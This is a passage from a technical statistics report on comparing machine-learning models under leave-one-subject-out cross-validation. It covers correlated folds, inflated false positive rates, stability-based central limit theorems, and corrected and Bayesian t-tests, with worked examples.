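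The ten differences are compatible with very different values of $\rho$ and $\sigma^2$. Their variance is 9.34, which is what one would expect if $\sigma^2 = 9.34$ and $\rho = 0$, if $\sigma^2 = 10.4$ and $\rho = 0.1$, or if $\sigma^2 = 18.7$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The true standard errors in these cases are 0.97, 1.40 and 3.21 points, respectively.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator computed from the scores of one cross-validation run is unbiased for the variance of the mean score under every distribution. The theorem applies to LOSO, and it covers paired differences between two algorithms as well as the error of one.

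1. An unbiased estimator must have an expected value equal to $\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\sigma^2$, the variance of the mean. Only products of two differences have expected values built from these quantities, so the estimator must have the form $\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,d_i d_j$ with fixed weights $W_{ij}$.
2. The expected value of $d_i^2$ is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, and that of $d_i d_j$ for two different subjects is $\rho\sigma^2+\mu^2$. If $a$ is the total weight on the squares and $c$ the total weight on the products of different subjects, the estimator's expected value is $a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + c(\rho\sigma^2+\mu^2)$.
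3. Matching the terms in $\sigma^2$ and $\rho\sigma^2$ requires $a = 1/n$ and $c = (n-1)/n$, which add up to 1.
4. The variance does not depend on the true mean $\mu$, so the terms in $\mu^2$ have to cancel. That requires $a + c = 0$, which contradicts step 3.

Knowing the true mean would remove the contradiction but would not provide a usable test. Under the null hypothesis, $\mu$ is zero, and the weights in step 3 give the estimator $\bar d^2$. Dividing $\bar d$ by the square root of this estimate yields 1 or −1 for every data set.

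When each fold contains several subjects, the argument also includes a covariance between subjects in the same fold. Bengio and Grandvalet remark that leave-one-out cross-validation simplifies the problem by removing this term, but that an unbiased estimator still doesn't exist. Splitting the same data repeatedly doesn't help either, because the new scores come from the same people and are not independent repetitions of the study.

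The theorem rules out an estimator that works for all distributions. It does not rule out estimators that assume something about $\rho$, or designs with more than one ordinary cross-validation run. It also does not imply that the bias is large in any given case, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Simulated error rates

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, measured the problem in 1998 in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. His null hypothesis was that two algorithms have the same error rate on average over random training sets of a fixed size, which in this report's terms is a claim about expected test error. He listed four sources of chance variation that a test has to allow for: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness within the algorithm, and mislabelled cases.

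Dietterich compared five significance tests. The paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation had an acceptable false positive rate in an idealised simulation that left out some of the variation in training data, but the rate was "consistently elevated" when he ran real learning algorithms on realistic data. The t-test on repeated random splits into training and test data did much worse, and he advised researchers never to use it.

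Dietterich did not condemn the cross-validated t-test in the same way, partly because it was the best of the five tests at detecting real differences, as he notes in his abstract. Some of that advantage probably comes from rejecting the null hypothesis too readily, which raises the test's false positive rate but also means it detects more real differences.

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the covariance using linear regression with 30 features and ten folds. The covariance between folds accounted for an important part of the variance of the average error in small samples, but in large samples nearly all of the variance came from the individual errors, because every training set produced almost the same model. When they made about 5% of the cases outliers, with features ten times as spread out as the rest, the covariance contributed about as much as the individual errors did, even with 20 times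 as many training cases as features. In the formula for the variance of the mean, $(n-1)\rho$ is then close to 1, and ignoring the covariance would make the standard error too small by a factor of at least 1.4.

Bates and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which only four affected the outcome. Many medical data sets also have far more features than cases. They trained a form of logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Even the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on each data set and computed the usual 90% interval for the model's error rate, treating the 90 test results as independent. The intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%.

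The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Setting $f^2 = 2.65$ and $n = 90$ in the formula above shows that an average correlation of 0.018 between two cases' errors is enough to cause this. A correlation that small is impossible to spot by looking at the data.

These intervals are for the error of one model. Subtracting one condition's errors from another's cancels some of the chance variation from the training data, but also some of the variation between test cases. The correlation between differences can therefore be lower or higher than the correlation between errors, so it has to be measured directly in an experiment that compares two conditions.

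Zeng and colleagues ran such an experiment on a large scale. They took their data from four sources: images of handwritten digits, brain scans with the person's age as the target, maps of forest cover, and networks of biochemical reactions. Each simulation had these steps:

1. Draw a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases from one of the large data sets.
2. Make two copies. In each copy, choose the same percentage of cases at random and shuffle their labels.
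3. Run the same learning procedure on both copies with the same folds, and score the models on the original, unshuffled labels.
4. Apply a paired test to the differences between the two copies.
5. Repeat the process on other samples, usually 100 in total with no cases in common, and count the significant results.

Neither copy has an advantage on average, so every significant result is a false positive. The 420 scenarios differed in data source, sample size, share of shuffled labels and how the models were tuned. With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test both had an average false positive rate of about 19%. The rate was clearly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios.

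For ten normally distributed differences, a false positive rate of 19% corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.13$. This equivalence is rough because the 19% is an average over very different scenarios, but it shows that a correlation of ordinary size could account for the result.

The design may favour high correlation. Both models use the same algorithm and are scored against the same correct labels, so any difference between them must come from the training labels, which the folds largely share. Two different algorithms would also disagree about individual cases because they work differently, which would add variation that the folds do not share. Zeng and colleagues again found that tests which ignore the dependence failed when they used another simulation scheme, so the problem is not limited to this way of creating equal models.

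### Repeating cross-validation

Many researchers repeat ten-fold cross-validation with new random splits to get a more stable average. When Zeng and colleagues repeated it 30 times and ran the test on all 300 differences, the average false positive rate rose to 77%, and the test failed in every scenario.

Two equally good procedures will almost never perform identically on a finite data set. Repeating the cross-validation on the same data estimates this gap more precisely, but the gap settles at a nonzero value. The t-test's standard error, meanwhile, falls towards zero because it is divided by the square root of the number of differences. With enough repetitions, the false positive rate therefore approaches 100%. Repetitions can still make the average more stable, and they do no harm if they don't increase the sample size used in the test.

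LOSO has only one possible split, so repeating it changes only the random seeds. A researcher who enters every combination of seed and subject in a t-test wrongly treats the repeated scores for each subject as independent.

Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues show in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* how much the set-up of cross-validation can affect the outcome of a test. They used brain scans to classify people by Alzheimer's disease, autism or sex. In each fold, they trained a logistic regression and made two altered versions of it, one by adding a vector of random numbers to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same vector. They compared the two versions with a paired t-test, using between 2 and 50 folds and up to ten repetitions, and ran each set-up 100 times.

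In the largest data set, a study of adolescents, repeating cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. Increasing the number of folds from 2 to 50 raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test gave more conservative p-values, but its results also varied with the set-up.

Some of these significant results reflect real differences. Jafrasteh and colleagues used the same random vector in every fold of a run, and that vector may by chance improve the coefficients when added and worsen them when subtracted. One version would then be better on new people. The growth in significant results with more repetitions is still an artefact, because splitting the same people again gives no information about new ones.

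They also compared five ordinary classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, using 25 combinations of folds and repetitions and four statistical tests. In the adolescent data, none of the ten pairs of classifiers differed significantly in all 100 analyses, but at least nine pairs did in some of them. A researcher could therefore get a significant result by trying different set-ups. LOSO removes much of this freedom because the number of subjects fixes the number of folds, but the researcher regains it if they can switch between LOSO and ten-fold cross-validation after seeing the results.

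### From ten-fold cross-validation to LOSO

LOSO with ten subjects is ten-fold cross-validation with one person in each fold. Each model trains on nine of the ten subjects, and any two models share eight of their nine training subjects, the same proportions as in the simulations. The sources of correlation are therefore the same, and the formulas for $\bar d$ and $s^2$ apply without change, though the size of $\rho$ may differ.

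Each fold in the ten-fold simulations of Zeng and colleagues contained between 10 and 200 cases. Averaging over these cases reduces the effect of differences between them but not the chance variation that all the folds share, which raises the correlation between fold averages. A LOSO fold contains only one person, whose peculiarities are not averaged out of $d_i$, so $\rho$ should be lower for the same data.

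A lower $\rho$ doesn't by itself make the test safer, because LOSO also produces more folds. Suppose a study has 100 people, and the differences for any two of them have correlation 0.01. With LOSO, $f^2 = (1+99\times0.01)/0.99 = 2.01$. With ten folds of ten people, the average difference in a fold has variance $\sigma^2(1+9\times0.01)/10 = 0.109\,\sigma^2$. The covariance between two folds is $0.01\,\sigma^2$, so their correlation is 0.092, and $f^2 = (1+9\times0.092)/0.908 = 2.01$. The t statistic is too large by a factor of 1.42 in both cases, even though the correlation is nine times as high with ten folds.

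The two tests agree exactly only if people in the same fold are no more alike than people in different folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, people in the same fold are scored by the same trained model, which can make their differences more similar. In a test on fold averages, $s^2$ reflects some of this similarity, but in a test that enters every case separately it does not. When Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the biochemical networks, the false positive rate with one ten-fold run was 24% for fold averages and 38% for individual cases. After 30 repetitions, the rates were 81% and 84%.

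They found a similar gap on the forest data with DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs and treats all cases as independent. Its false positive rate was 21% with one run, compared with 13% for the paired t-test on fold averages. In LOSO, a different model scores each subject, so the higher rates for individual cases do not apply directly. They are more relevant to researchers who pool the predictions from all folds and apply DeLong's test.

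One experiment by Bengio and Grandvalet extends to leave-one-out cross-validation. They took samples of 120 cases and varied the number of folds from 2 to 120, which is leave-one-out. The variance of the average error and the components of that variance changed smoothly over the whole range, both with and without outliers. The covariance therefore does not seem to vanish or increase abruptly at leave-one-out. But this experiment measured the error of linear regression and did not compare two procedures.

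These experiments also had one entry per case and generally used samples of more than 60 cases. A typical LOSO study has 10 to 30 people, with many recordings from each, and often trains a neural network. A network trained on nine people may change considerably when one of them is replaced, which would tend to strengthen the correlation between folds. Large differences in how much individuals gain would weaken it. The average rate of 19% is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary learning tasks, but the rate in a particular LOSO study could be well above or below that. A more relevant simulation would draw people, each with all their recordings, from a data set large enough to provide many separate studies of ten.

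### How common the mistake is

To find out how researchers handle the problem, Zeng and colleagues searched biomedical journals with an impact factor of at least 15 and found 1,875 papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that compared model performance. More than half of these did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval for the comparison. Only 210 described a test on cross-validation results clearly enough to judge whether it accounted for dependence between folds.

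Of these 210 papers, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test. The proportion did not change detectably over the five years. It was no lower in journals with higher impact factors or stricter policies on statistics, or in papers that shared their data and code. Among fields with at least ten papers, neuroscience had the lowest proportion, at 84%.

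Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers make this mistake because they don't know about the problem rather than because they are careless, and they acknowledge making it in their own earlier papers. The survey covered cross-validation in general, so it has no separate figure for LOSO. It also excluded every paper with an unclear description, and those papers are unlikely to have done better.

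They caution that an invalid test does not make a finding false. Correlation between folds affects the standard error, the p-value and the confidence interval, but it does not bias the average difference. A large enough effect stays significant under a stricter test. With ten subjects and $\rho = 0.1$, the reported $t$ must exceed 3.29 instead of 2.26 to be significant, which means a reported p-value below about 0.01. Ergezer's comparison of two EEG models over 20 matched folds, with $t = 3.13$, would remain significant if $\rho$ were below about 0.058. At $\rho = 0.1$, the corrected $t$ would be 1.74, with a p-value of about 0.10.

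## When the uncorrected test is valid

Most of the evidence against the uncorrected test concerns expected test error. But in any one of Zeng and colleagues' simulated studies, the models trained on one copy of the data may really have been slightly better than those trained on the other, and would have stayed better on new cases. A significant result would then be correct about those models, even though it was wrong about the learning procedure.

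The strongest case for the ordinary t-test is when a claim is about k-fold test error, because luck in the choice of training subjects is then part of what the researcher wants to measure. Much of the shift shared by all folds moves the target along with the mean, so it does not belong in the standard error. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that this reasoning holds in large samples if the comparison is stable enough.

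### Loss stability

Let $Z_i$ be all the data recorded from subject $i$. The theorem assumes that $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are independent data points, which is reasonable for different people but not for recordings of the same person. Let $h(Z_0, Z)$ be the difference between the two conditions' scores on a test subject $Z_0$ when both train on the subjects in $Z$. The per-subject difference $d_i$ is then $h(Z_i, Z_{-i})$, where $Z_{-i}$ is the data from everyone except subject $i$.

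Part of this difference is typical of the trained models, and part is particular to the test subject. Subtracting the models' average difference over new people leaves the second part:

$$h'(Z_0, Z) = h(Z_0, Z) - \mathbb{E}[h(Z_0, Z) \mid Z].$$

Loss stability is the average squared change in this part when a new person replaces one training subject:

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[(h'(Z_0, Z) - h'(Z_0, Z^*))^2\big],$$

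where $Z^*$ is the training group after the replacement. Despite the name, a low value of $\gamma$ means high stability.

If the replacement raises everyone's difference by 2 points, nobody's difference changes relative to the average, so the replacement adds nothing to $\gamma$. If it instead raises the difference by 2 points for half of all people and lowers it by 2 for the other half, the squared change relative to the average is 4. Loss stability therefore does not measure chance variation in the training data that affects all test subjects equally, which is the kind that inflates the false positive rate for claims about expected test error.

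### The central limit theorem

Let $\sigma_p^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h(Z_0, Z) \mid Z_0])$. This is the variance between people in the difference that each would show on average over many training groups. Let $R_n$ be the difference in k-fold test error, that is, the average difference that the models trained in this run would show on new people. If the subjects are independent draws from one population and $n\gamma/\sigma_p^2$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, then, under a mild condition on extreme values,

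$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar d - R_n)}{\sigma_p} \to N(0, 1).$$

The argument has four steps.

1. Subtract from each $d_i$ the average difference of the models that produced it. What remains is $h'(Z_i, Z_{-i})$, and the mean of these terms over the subjects is $\bar d - R_n$.
2. Split each term into a part that depends on subject $i$ alone and a part that depends on how subject $i$ happens to combine with the training group.
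3. The first parts are independent because the subjects are, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies to them.
4. The second parts are not independent. Under LOSO, however, their sum divided by $\sqrt n$ has a variance of at most $\tfrac{3}{2}(n-1)\gamma$, which is negligible if $\gamma$ is small enough compared with $\sigma_p^2/n$.

The theorem covers any number of folds up to leave-one-out, for which no earlier result gave both a limiting distribution and a way to estimate its variance.

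### The variance estimate is the t-test's own

To use the theorem, a researcher needs an estimate of $\sigma_p^2$. Bayle and colleagues give two. One measures the spread within each fold, so it needs at least two data points per fold and does not work for LOSO. The other averages the squared distance of every score from the overall mean, and with one subject per fold it becomes

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,s^2.$$

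The t-test's $s^2$ is therefore $n/(n-1)$ times this estimate, and the factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The estimate is consistent for LOSO under the theorem's conditions and one more mild condition, that replacing a single training subject changes the scores very little when $n$ is large.

Bayle and colleagues list the cross-validated t-test among popular methods that have no guarantee of correctness. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, that test uses the averages of the ten folds, whereas the method they propose uses every case. Under LOSO, each fold average is one subject's score, so the two methods differ only in the factor $n/(n-1)$ and the critical value. The uncorrected paired t-test is therefore a valid large-sample test of a difference in k-fold test error under LOSO.

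In the running example, Bayle and colleagues' method gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003, compared with 0.02 from the t-test. The t-test's interval is 22% wider with ten subjects and 6% wider with thirty, so the t-test is the more cautious choice in a small study.

### What the theorem needs

A researcher who relies on this result needs five things:

1. **Independent subjects.** Relatives, or people who shared a recording session with its own technical faults, may not qualify.
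2. **Many subjects.** The theorem describes a limit and does not guarantee any particular error rate for ten people or for thirty.
3. **A stable comparison.** What counts is $\gamma$ relative to $\sigma_p^2/n$, so the same instability does more harm when people's gains vary little.
4. **A claim about the models trained in this run.**
5. **Fixed random seeds.** The theorem takes the randomness of training as given, so the conclusion covers models trained with those particular seeds.

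Nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, are among the learning procedures known to be stable. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is also stable under certain conditions. A stable procedure can still overfit. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case makes no errors on its training data, but replacing one of many training cases rarely changes its prediction for a new case.

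Bayle and colleagues tested their method on records of particle collisions and flight delays. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 700 to 11,000 cases, and ran ten-fold cross-validation. With strongly regularised networks and shallow decision trees, their test's false positive rate stayed below 5%, and it detected real differences more often than the alternatives. In another experiment, with leave-one-out cross-validation and ridge regression, 95% confidence intervals for a single model's error contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

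They then made the neural network and the random forest less stable, by weakening the network's regularisation and growing deeper trees. The false positive rate rose above 5% for every test except one, which used a single split into training and test data. But the intervals for each unstable procedure's own error remained accurate. Errors vary much more between cases than differences in error do, so the same instability affected these intervals less.

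The third requirement is demanding for a small study, such as one with ten subjects and $\sigma_p = 3$ points, which is close to the spread in the running example. The bound in step 4 then guarantees that the neglected part is at most a tenth of $\sigma_p^2$ only if $13.5\gamma \le 0.9$, or $\gamma \le 0.067$. If each person has 100 recordings, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 1 point. Under this limit, replacing one of the nine training subjects could change the difference by 1 point, relative to the average change, for only about one new person in fifteen. A network trained on nine people is unlikely to be that stable. Because step 4 gives only an upper bound, the test may still work when $\gamma$ is larger, but the theorem is no longer a reason to expect it.

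Methods with finite-sample guarantees exist but are of little practical use here. Bayle and colleagues tried one on ridge regression, and its narrowest interval was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their own method.

### Two stable procedures can make an unstable comparison

*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) proves that a comparison of two procedures can be unstable even when each procedure is stable. The paper defines relative loss stability as $r = n\gamma/\sigma_p^2$, which has to approach zero for the central limit theorem to apply. When two procedures converge on the same predictions, the difference between them shrinks, and so does $\sigma_p^2$. The instability $\gamma$ shrinks too, but it may not shrink fast enough for $r$ to approach zero.

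The main example compares two fits of the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The two penalties differ slightly, as they might when a researcher is tuning a method. The data are as favourable as possible, with a linear true relationship, independent normal features and normal noise. At least one feature has no effect on the outcome. The ridge row in this table comes from simulation and the others from proofs.

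| Quantity assessed | $\sigma_p^2$ | $\gamma$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one Lasso fit | does not shrink to zero | shrinks faster than $1/n$ | approaches 0 |
| Difference between two Lasso fits | at most of order $1/n^2$ | at least of order $1/n^{2.5}$ | grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$ |
| Difference between two ridge fits | of order $1/n^2$ | of order $1/n^4$ | approaches 0 |

Soft-thresholding, a simpler relative of the Lasso, shows where the instability comes from. It moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets any coefficient smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. With penalties of the size researchers typically select, this threshold is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the thresholds of the two versions differ by about $1/n$.

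1. If a feature has no real effect, its estimated coefficient varies around zero by about $1/\sqrt n$, so it often falls near the thresholds.
2. When the estimate is beyond both thresholds, the two versions differ by about $1/n$. When it is below both, they both give zero and do not differ at all.
3. Replacing one training case moves the estimate by about $1/n$, which carries it across the thresholds with probability of about $1/\sqrt n$.
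4. When that happens, the gap between the versions appears or disappears, a squared change of about $1/n^2$. On average the squared change is therefore about $1/n^{2.5}$, while the theorem needs it to be well below $\sigma_p^2/n$, or $1/n^3$.

If every feature has a real effect, the estimates stay far from the thresholds in large samples and the soft-thresholding comparison is stable. Even one irrelevant feature makes the comparison unstable.

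Bayle, Janson and Mackey simulated samples of 100 to 100,000 cases with ten features, six of them irrelevant. At the largest sample size, intervals for the error of one Lasso fit contained the true value about as often as intended, at every confidence level. Intervals for the difference in error between two fits contained it far less often than intended, even when computed from the true $\sigma_p^2$. The variance estimate a researcher would use in practice was also too small. More data would not have fixed the intervals, because $r$ grows with the sample size.

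If each procedure is stable by itself, the researcher can safely compute a 97.5% interval for each procedure's error and take the lowest and highest differences the two intervals allow. The resulting interval for the difference has at least 95% coverage, but it loses the benefit of pairing. If the ten subjects' scores had a standard deviation of 11 points under each condition, the interval in the running example would be $2.7 \pm 18.7$ points instead of $2.7 \pm 2.2$. In one of the simulations, the safe interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the usual one.

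The paper leaves open whether relative instability always makes the usual interval wrong. The two-rater example in the previous section suggests that it doesn't always. In that example, the models predict the average rating of the training subjects, and a test subject's deviation $h'$ equals $-2$ times that person's true value times the gap between the two raters' training averages. The gap averages zero over many training groups, so $\sigma_p^2$ is zero and the comparison is as relatively unstable as possible. Within a single large study, however, the gap is almost the same in every fold, and given the gap, the deviations are nearly independent, so the t-test's 95% interval contains the difference in k-fold test error about 95% of the time. But with very noisy ratings ($\tau^2 = 6$), the same interval misses the difference in expected test error, which is zero, about 26% of the time.

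Bayle, Janson and Mackey make claims only about soft-thresholding and the Lasso, but many LOSO studies compare a network with a slightly altered version of itself, where $\sigma_p^2$ is likely to be small. A small $\sigma_p^2$ is probably less of a concern when the conditions differ substantially, as with two unrelated kinds of input. Two unstable procedures may also form a stable pair if a change in the training data affects both in the same way.

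### Why expected test error is harder

In *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, Austern and Zhou (2020) proved a related central limit theorem centred on expected test error. It requires more stability, because shifts that affect all test subjects equally now count as instability, and the combined effect of replacing two training cases must meet a further condition. In *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, Lei (2025) simplifies the proofs of both theorems and identifies a condition under which the two targets become equivalent.

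When they are not equivalent, the uncorrected test uses the wrong variance for expected test error. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive what it leaves out. Each person influences the average score in two ways, as a test subject and as a training subject for everyone else. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of a person's influence through training, scaled by the number of training subjects, and let $c$ be the covariance between that influence and the person's own average difference as a test subject. For stable procedures and large $n$,

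$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_t^2 + 2c}{n},$$

whereas $s^2/n$ estimates only $\sigma_p^2/n$.

Under LOSO, the between-fold correlation is then roughly $(\sigma_t^2 + 2c)/(n\sigma_p^2)$. It falls only in proportion to $1/n$, so adding subjects does not reduce the inflation of the false positive rate.

O'Connell and Speiser find that the missing terms vanish when a procedure is scored by the same smooth measure of error that it minimises in training, as when logistic regression is scored by log-loss. The trained model is already near the minimum, so small changes to it hardly affect its average error. LOSO studies usually train networks to minimise a smooth loss but report accuracy, F1 or AUC, so this exception does not cover them. In a simulation with a simple smoothing method scored by the squared error of its predicted probabilities, the missing terms made up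 45% of the variance. A nominal 95% interval would then miss the expected test error about 15% of the time.

One might hope for a better test that works for expected test error without special assumptions. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that any such test has very little power. They consider tests that may train the procedures as often as they like, on real or artificial data, but cannot analyse how the procedures work internally. The test must keep its false positive rate at or below $\alpha$ for all procedures and all populations. Suppose $N$ subjects are available and the claim is about models trained on $m$ subjects. For large $N$, the power is then at most about

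$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/m},$$

where $\delta$ is the true advantage of one procedure and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest advantage that any model could have over another in that population.

In LOSO, $N/m$ is $n/(n-1)$, or nearly 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$, power is only about 10% even for the largest possible advantage. To reach 80% power, $N$ must be at least about four times $m$ for the largest possible advantage, and nearly 30 times $m$ for an advantage a tenth as large. Resampling does not overcome this limit. Luo and Barber show that a very simple test comes close to it, at least when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. The test divides the subjects into separate groups, trains on all but one person in each group, and tests on the person left out.

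An invented example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose one person in twenty has unusual signals, and a new procedure fails completely whenever its training data include such a person. A study of ten people has a 60% chance of including none of them. All ten models would then work, and the new procedure would look excellent. The conclusion about those ten models would be correct, but 37% of future training groups of nine people would include at least one person with unusual signals, and no one could detect this from the study's data.

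Luo and Barber prove that assuming stability does not change the limit on power unless the procedures are so stable that different training samples produce models with almost the same average error. A claim about such a procedure is close to a claim about any one of its models, although the remaining gap can still matter for a confidence interval, as the terms $\sigma_t^2$ and $c$ show. Loss stability is a weaker property and does not in general make a procedure this stable. A test must therefore assume something more about the procedures or the population to have useful power for expected test error.

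### LOSO studies with 10 to 30 subjects

A typical LOSO study can usually meet the requirement of independent subjects, but it has far fewer subjects than the 700 or more cases in the experiments that support the theorem. Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how the large-sample results relate to the undercoverage they found with 90 cases. They add that stability may fail in small samples or with many features. LOSO studies that train on brain recordings often have few subjects and many features.

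Luo and Barber cite a result by Kim and Barber that limits how well any black-box test can establish from data that a network is stable. Evidence of instability is easier to find. A researcher could leave out two subjects at a time and check how much each subject's difference changes, relative to the average change, when one more subject is missing from the training data. For ten subjects, this takes 45 further training runs per condition. Large changes would be a reason not to rely on the theorem. Small changes would be encouraging but could not rule out a rare kind of person who disrupts training.

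The uncorrected test is best suited to studies of particular trained models, such as Ergezer's test of how existing networks perform at a lower sampling rate. It is least convincing when two nearly identical procedures differ by a fraction of a point. Most LOSO papers fall between these cases and draw conclusions about a method. Ergezer's comparison over 20 matched folds can support the claim that the S5 models he trained would beat his EEGXF models on similar people, if 20 subjects are enough and the comparison is stable. The central limit theorem for k-fold test error does not extend to his broader claim about the S5 architecture.

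## Tests that allow for correlated folds

A claim about expected test error needs a standard error that includes the variation shared by all the folds, which researchers cannot estimate from one run of LOSO. Some tests assume a value for the between-fold correlation $\rho$. Others change the cross-validation so that researchers can estimate the shared variation, which requires extra training runs and usually smaller training sets.

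### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio proposed the most common correction in 2003. It keeps the differences from ordinary cross-validation and changes only the standard error. Only six studies in the survey by Zeng and colleagues used a test that allows for correlated folds, and four of them used this correction.

1. Run cross-validation under both conditions and compute the $J$ differences, their mean $\bar d$ and their variance $s^2$.
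2. In the standard error, replace $1/J$ with $1/J + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, where $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the sizes of the test and training sets.
3. Divide $\bar d$ by the new standard error and compare the result with a t distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom.

LOSO has $n$ differences, one test subject and $n-1$ training subjects per fold, so

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}+\dfrac{1}{n-1}}}.$$

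In the running example, the factor under the square root is $1/10+1/9 = 0.211$. As in the earlier calculation with $\rho = 0.1$, $t$ falls from 2.79 to 1.92 and $p$ rises from about 0.02 to about 0.09.

The correction divides the ordinary t statistic by $\sqrt{(2n-1)/(n-1)}$, which is 1.45 for ten subjects and 1.43 for twenty, and approaches $\sqrt 2$. A reader can therefore correct a published LOSO result without the data. For Ergezer's comparison over 20 matched folds, the correction reduces $t$ from 3.13 to 2.18, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. For the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, with 15 volunteers, it raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.09, even before adjusting for multiple comparisons.

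For LOSO, the formula is equivalent to assuming that $\rho = 1/n$. Nadeau and Bengio derived this value for repeated random splits, in which the researcher draws a new test set of $m$ cases from the $N$ available each time. Two test sets share $m^2/N$ cases on average. If scores depended only on the test cases, the averages over two test sets would have a correlation of $m/N$, which is the value the correction uses. In LOSO, no two test sets overlap, so this source of correlation is absent. The remaining correlation comes from the training data, which the derivation leaves out.

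Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, say that the assumed correlation models overlapping training sets and also works well for ordinary cross-validation. Zeng and colleagues object that the real correlation probably depends on how the algorithm and the data interact, which a formula based on sample sizes cannot capture.

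The assumed correlation of $\rho = 1/n$ is at least plausible. In O'Connell and Speiser's large-sample formula, it implies that half the variance of the mean comes from people's influence as training subjects, and the true share in their simulation was 45%. The correction does worse in the example of two very noisy raters, where the true variance in a large study is three times the ordinary t-test's estimate. The correction only doubles that estimate, so it lowers the false positive rate from 26% to about 11%.

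With ten subjects and normally distributed differences, the corrected test has a false positive rate of exactly 5% if $\rho$ is 0.1 and about 11% if $\rho$ is 0.2. If the folds are independent, the rate is only about 1%, but the test loses much of its power. It then detects a true gain of one standard deviation only about half the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary test.

The corrected test can be valid with few subjects, but like the ordinary t-test, it needs the differences to be roughly normal. The correction enlarges the standard error, so it does not carry over directly to the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests, which do not use one.

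Repeated training runs make the test easy to misuse. If a researcher with ten subjects and ten seeds enters all 100 differences instead of averaging each subject's differences across seeds, the factor under the square root shrinks from 0.211 to 0.121. Zeng and colleagues found a related mistake in repeated ten-fold cross-validation, where some researchers average the ten folds within each repetition and apply the correction to those averages. The averages are much more strongly correlated than single folds, so the false positive rate is high.

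### The Bayesian correlated t-test

Corani and Benavoli compute the probability that the new condition is better, which a p-value does not give. They describe their uncertainty about the true mean difference $\mu$ with a probability distribution, called the prior before they see the data and the posterior afterwards.

1. Assume that the differences are jointly normal, with a common mean $\mu$, a common variance and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair.
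2. Set $\rho$ to the value in the corrected t-test. Corani and Benavoli prove that estimating it by maximum likelihood always gives zero, whatever the data.
3. Choose a prior for the mean and the variance.
4. Combine the prior with the data to get the posterior for $\mu$.

If the prior favours no value of $\mu$ over any other, the posterior is a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. It is centred on $\bar d$, and its scale is the standard error from the corrected t-test. In the running example, the centre is 2.7 points and the scale is 1.40.

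The posterior probability that the new condition is better at all is about 96%, which is one minus the corrected t-test's one-sided p-value of 0.043. A researcher who requires a probability of 95% would announce an improvement, while one who requires a two-sided p-value below 0.05 would not. Their conclusions differ only because the first rule is one-sided.

The posterior also gives the probability that the difference is too small to matter in practice. The researcher sets a range around zero that counts as too small, called the region of practical equivalence, and computes how much of the posterior lies inside it. For a region from −1 to +1 point, the limits are $(-1-2.7)/1.40 = -2.63$ and $(1-2.7)/1.40 = -1.21$ in units of the scale. The t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has 1.4% of its probability below the first limit and 12.9% below the second. The probability of practical equivalence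 is about 11%, and the probability of a gain above 1 point is about 87%.

These probabilities depend on the assumed correlation:

| Assumed ρ | Better at all | Better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point of zero | Worse by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 94% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 87% | 11% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 81% | 15% | 3.6% |

The 87% probability is based on the same ten differences and the same assumed $\rho$ as the p-value of 0.09, so it isn't stronger evidence. It also depends on the prior. Under a flat prior, a gain of 40 points is as plausible as a gain of 1 point, which few researchers would accept. With $\rho = 0.1$, the ten differences carry as much information about the mean as $10/1.9 = 5.3$ independent ones. A prior centred on zero, with as much information as one independent observation, would lower the estimate from 2.7 to about 2.3 points. With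 few subjects, the choice of prior can therefore change the conclusion, so researchers should fix both the prior and the region before they see the scores.

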